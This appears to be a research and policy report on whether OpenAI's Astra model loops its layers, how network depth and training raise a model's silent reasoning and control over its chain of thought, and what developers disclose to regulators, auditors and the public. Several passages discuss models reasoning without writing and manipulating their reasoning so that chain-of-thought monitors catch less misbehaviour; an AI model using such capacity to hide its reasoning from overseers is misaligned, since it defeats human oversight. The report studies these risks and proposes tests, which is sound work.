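Architecture limits how much a model can compute between readable points, while training determines how much of that capacity it uses and what it writes. Csordás and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made little use of many of its later layers, so better training could increase silent reasoning in a network of the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to do in a single pass what it would otherwise write out in several steps, without changing its NLS depth.

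OpenAI attributes Astra's decline mainly to training and general ability. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gave several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training makes them more capable even when they don't write out their reasoning.

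The system card makes a narrower claim, that OpenAI is "quite confident" architectural changes don't account for the increase in Astra's control over its chain of thought. That control grew during reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that training played a part. But the claim doesn't cover the jump in Astra's ability to reason without writing, the ability that extra depth should help most. OpenAI also found that the two abilities rise together, so an architectural cause of one could indirectly affect the other.

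Mowshowitz doubts that general progress fully explains Astra's result on unwritten mathematics. From its overall ability, he would have expected 5 to 9 minutes instead of about 30. This is one person's extrapolation, and the gap could also come from new training data or accidental pressure on the chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. They note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. But nobody has published a way to convert depth into minutes of mathematics, so we can't tell whether such an increase would be enough to explain the gap.

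A controlled comparison would settle much of this. A developer could train three models on the same data with the same reinforcement learning:

| Model | Blocks stored | Passes | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Looped | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Deep | 120 | 1 | 120 |

If the looped model reasoned better than the baseline without writing its reasoning down, and monitors caught less of its misbehaviour, the extra passes would be responsible. If the deep model changed in the same way, the cause would be depth, however the developer achieved it. The comparison would have to control for general ability, because a more capable model may write less on the same problem whatever its design.

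OpenAI could run two tests that take less compute. If Astra does loop, OpenAI could run the same weights with fewer passes and check whether unwritten reasoning got worse while performance with a chain of thought held up. This would work only if Astra was trained with varying numbers of passes. OpenAI could also test versions saved before reinforcement learning. If the jump in unwritten reasoning was already there, reinforcement learning can't have caused it, but pre-training data or architecture could still explain it. If the jump appeared only later, that would suggest reinforcement learning caused it, though a deeper network might also have made that training more effective.

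Only people with access to Astra can run these experiments. Until they do, the evidence supports training as a cause of Astra's greater control over what it writes, but doesn't show how much looping contributes to what it can do without writing.

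## What do developers withhold, and who is told?

OpenAI has chosen not to say whether Astra loops its layers, though many people at the company must know. Its main competitors keep similar facts about their own models secret. Laws and voluntary agreements give regulators, business customers and auditors access to some information that the public doesn't get.

### Reasons for secrecy

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's design in its 2023 report on the model. Competition was still a concern in November 2026, when OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a measure of how well the company's models predict text. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A competitor could copy a working design, so it would be worth more to them than a score.

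The safety argument for withholding is that publishing a design that makes powerful models cheaper to train also helps people who would build such a model without safeguards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic and Google justify withholding some information on security grounds. How convincing the argument is depends on which detail is withheld. A tested recipe for training a frontier model could be dangerous if misused, but learning only that a model runs some blocks twice would teach a competent team little, since several looped designs are already public.

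Wan and colleagues argue that companies should be more open, because transparency is necessary for holding them to account, limiting harm and promoting competition. They add that a high-level label is no longer enough because models have moved away from the plain transformer. Of the 13 companies they studied, 8, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their models' weights from theft. So even these two seem to accept that a company can describe sensitive matters in general terms without much risk.

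### The transparency index

The index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. The latest edition, from December 2025, has four questions about the model itself:

- Does the company disclose all the basic properties, including size and architecture?
- Does it describe the architecture in detail?
- Does it name any models that this one derives from?
- Does it give the time and computing power needed to run the model on a specified task?

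| Company | Model | Score on these four questions | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 0% | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 0% | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | No |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 75% | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 75% | Yes |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | Yes |

Anthropic's one point must have been for naming the models its own derive from, not for architecture, because six of the 13 companies scored zero on all four questions and the other seven all got that point. Similar counting shows that the five companies that describe their architecture in detail are the same five that release their weights: the four in the table and AI21 Labs. OpenAI follows the same pattern with its own models, describing gpt-oss in full and GPT-5 hardly at all.

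Google scored zero on the question about basic properties. It describes Gemini 2.5 as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, but the question also requires the model's size, which Google keeps secret.

IBM's overall score of 95 out of 100 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything, but IBM risks less by doing so. It estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and the model doesn't compete with the strongest ones. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers made several questions stricter. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

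### What regulators, customers and auditors receive

| Rule or agreement | Who receives information | Is architecture covered? | Is anything published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | EU and national authorities, and companies that build on the model | Yes, in general terms | The code only encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation |
| California's SB 53 | The public and a state agency | Not among the required items | Yes, a report for each new frontier model |
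| US order on testing before release | Federal agencies | They get access to the model, not necessarily its design | No requirement |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | Not mentioned | No commitment |

The European rules come closest to requiring an answer. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, part of the AI Act, lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the facts that a developer must give to companies building the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a form for this purpose, which asks for different amounts of detail for different readers:

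| Item on the form | EU AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them, in about 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters, to two significant figures | Yes | No | No |
| Range for the number of parameters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computation needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

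The form's example answer for architecture is "a transformer architecture", which reveals no more than Google's "transformer-based" does. Its top size range is anything above 1 trillion parameters, so a business customer couldn't tell from the form whether a model has 1.2 trillion or 6 trillion.

The AI Office could learn more, since a model's exact size and the computation it needs could together suggest looping. The Office can also ask for more information if its work requires it. But companies give the Office the documentation only on request, and each request must state a legal basis and a purpose. Everyone who receives the documentation must keep it confidential, so even a full answer about Astra would probably never reach the public.

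According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53, from 2025, requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model that covers its release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can meet these requirements without describing the network.

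Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers can remove trade secrets from these documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These descriptions rarely reveal anything about architecture, because a company that didn't have to include its design has no need to remove it. They could if a risk assessment relied on the design, for instance by arguing that a model has too few layers to plan an attack without writing the plan down. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal model use to the state. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, notes that these summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

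The federal arrangements are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. This access comes with confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Officials who can test a model don't automatically learn how it works. The government is also secretive about its own rules, Nolan (2026) reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

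In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess whether their controls and monitoring work, and report the results to an independent board committee. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors and until 31 January to put minimum standards in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

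A careful auditor might well ask about architecture, because it affects how much a chain-of-thought monitor can catch. But the accord does not entitle the auditor to an answer, and the auditor's findings go to the board.

### Signs of unpublished research

Companies can't easily hide whom they hire. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google, where he helped lead Gemini, to join OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper and was an early developer of mixture of experts. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced him as the new head of architecture research. In 2024, Google had paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him and some colleagues back from his start-up, Character.AI.

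The appointment shows that OpenAI considers architecture important enough for a leader of Shazeer's standing. It reveals little about Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later. A developer has to choose a network's basic design before the main training run, so he probably arrived too late to have much influence on Astra's design.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said in a talk that he expects someone to find a new architecture. He bet that it would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the idea that larger language models will lead to human-level AI, quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and notes that Altman didn't claim to have found such an architecture. Taken at face value, the remark is mild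 evidence that OpenAI had not secretly replaced the transformer at the time, since Altman was describing an architecture still to be discovered.

Google publishes some of its research on possible successors to the transformer. *Titans* (2024), by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni at Google Research, proposes adding a memory that is a small neural network. Its weights keep changing while the model reads, and unexpected text changes them more than predictable text. Attention handles recent text, and the memory stores what came earlier. The largest model in the main comparisons had 760 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has.

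Huxiu also describes a Google DeepMind paper, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, which argues that feedforward transformers are poor at tracking a changing situation. In a number-guessing game, for example, a model may give contradictory hints. The paper explains why Google might want a different design, but Google still called Gemini 3 Pro a transformer in November 2025.

Designs that work in small experiments often fail before they reach a product. A change that improves a small model may not improve a large one, and two changes that help separately may not help together. Small experiments take hours or days, whereas a company can make only a few attempts at the largest scale. Publications about new designs therefore show what researchers are trying, but most of these designs never reach a flagship model.

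Some researchers have left frontier companies to look for alternatives. The news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that at least one of their start-ups won't reveal what it is working on. According to the article, there is also little hard evidence that scaling up current models will stop working soon. That gives the large companies less reason to risk an expensive training run on an unfamiliar design.

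### A loss figure without a design

Pachocki's essay shows that a company can disclose a sensitive measurement without describing its network. The measurement is log-perplexity, also called loss. For each token in a text that the model hasn't trained on, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, the calculation would be:

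(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.92

OpenAI measured its models mainly on its internal code. The last column below converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
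| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |

Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree not to go below certain loss levels until they can monitor their models well enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing uneven improvement, with little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a steep fall from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Pachocki attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds in a footnote that the most recent models include "meaningful design contributions coming from AI", but doesn't specify whether "design" means the network, the training method or something else.

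A steep fall in loss doesn't prove that a company changed its architecture, because it could also have trained a larger model, used more or better text, or improved the optimiser. Published experiments have also lowered loss with extra residual streams and with looping. Only a controlled comparison between an old and a new design could show that architecture was responsible. The timing helps only a little. The fall began with GPT-5.3, so a looping technique that first appeared in Astra couldn't have started it.

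Part of the change could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the negative logarithms for a line of code add up to 9. The loss is 0.9 if the line is split into ten tokens and 1.0 if it is split into nine, although the model predicts the line equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies may need to report loss per byte of text to avoid this problem.

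Microsoft's own figure doesn't have this problem, because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokens and Microsoft tested it on OpenAI's data. Suleyman puts the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models with different designs can reach a similar loss, so this doesn't show that Microsoft and OpenAI build their networks the same way.

OpenAI's disclosure weakens the argument that developers must keep every internal measurement secret to stay competitive. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the figures can't be very sensitive commercially if OpenAI was willing to publish them, and that Anthropic should publish its own. Mowshowitz agrees but suggests a legal obstacle, since Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and US securities law restricts what it can safely announce until 14 December.

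OpenAI could treat depth the same way. It could report Astra's depth relative to an open-weight model's, as Sheffield and colleagues propose. This would give safety researchers a useful number without revealing to competitors how OpenAI achieved that depth.
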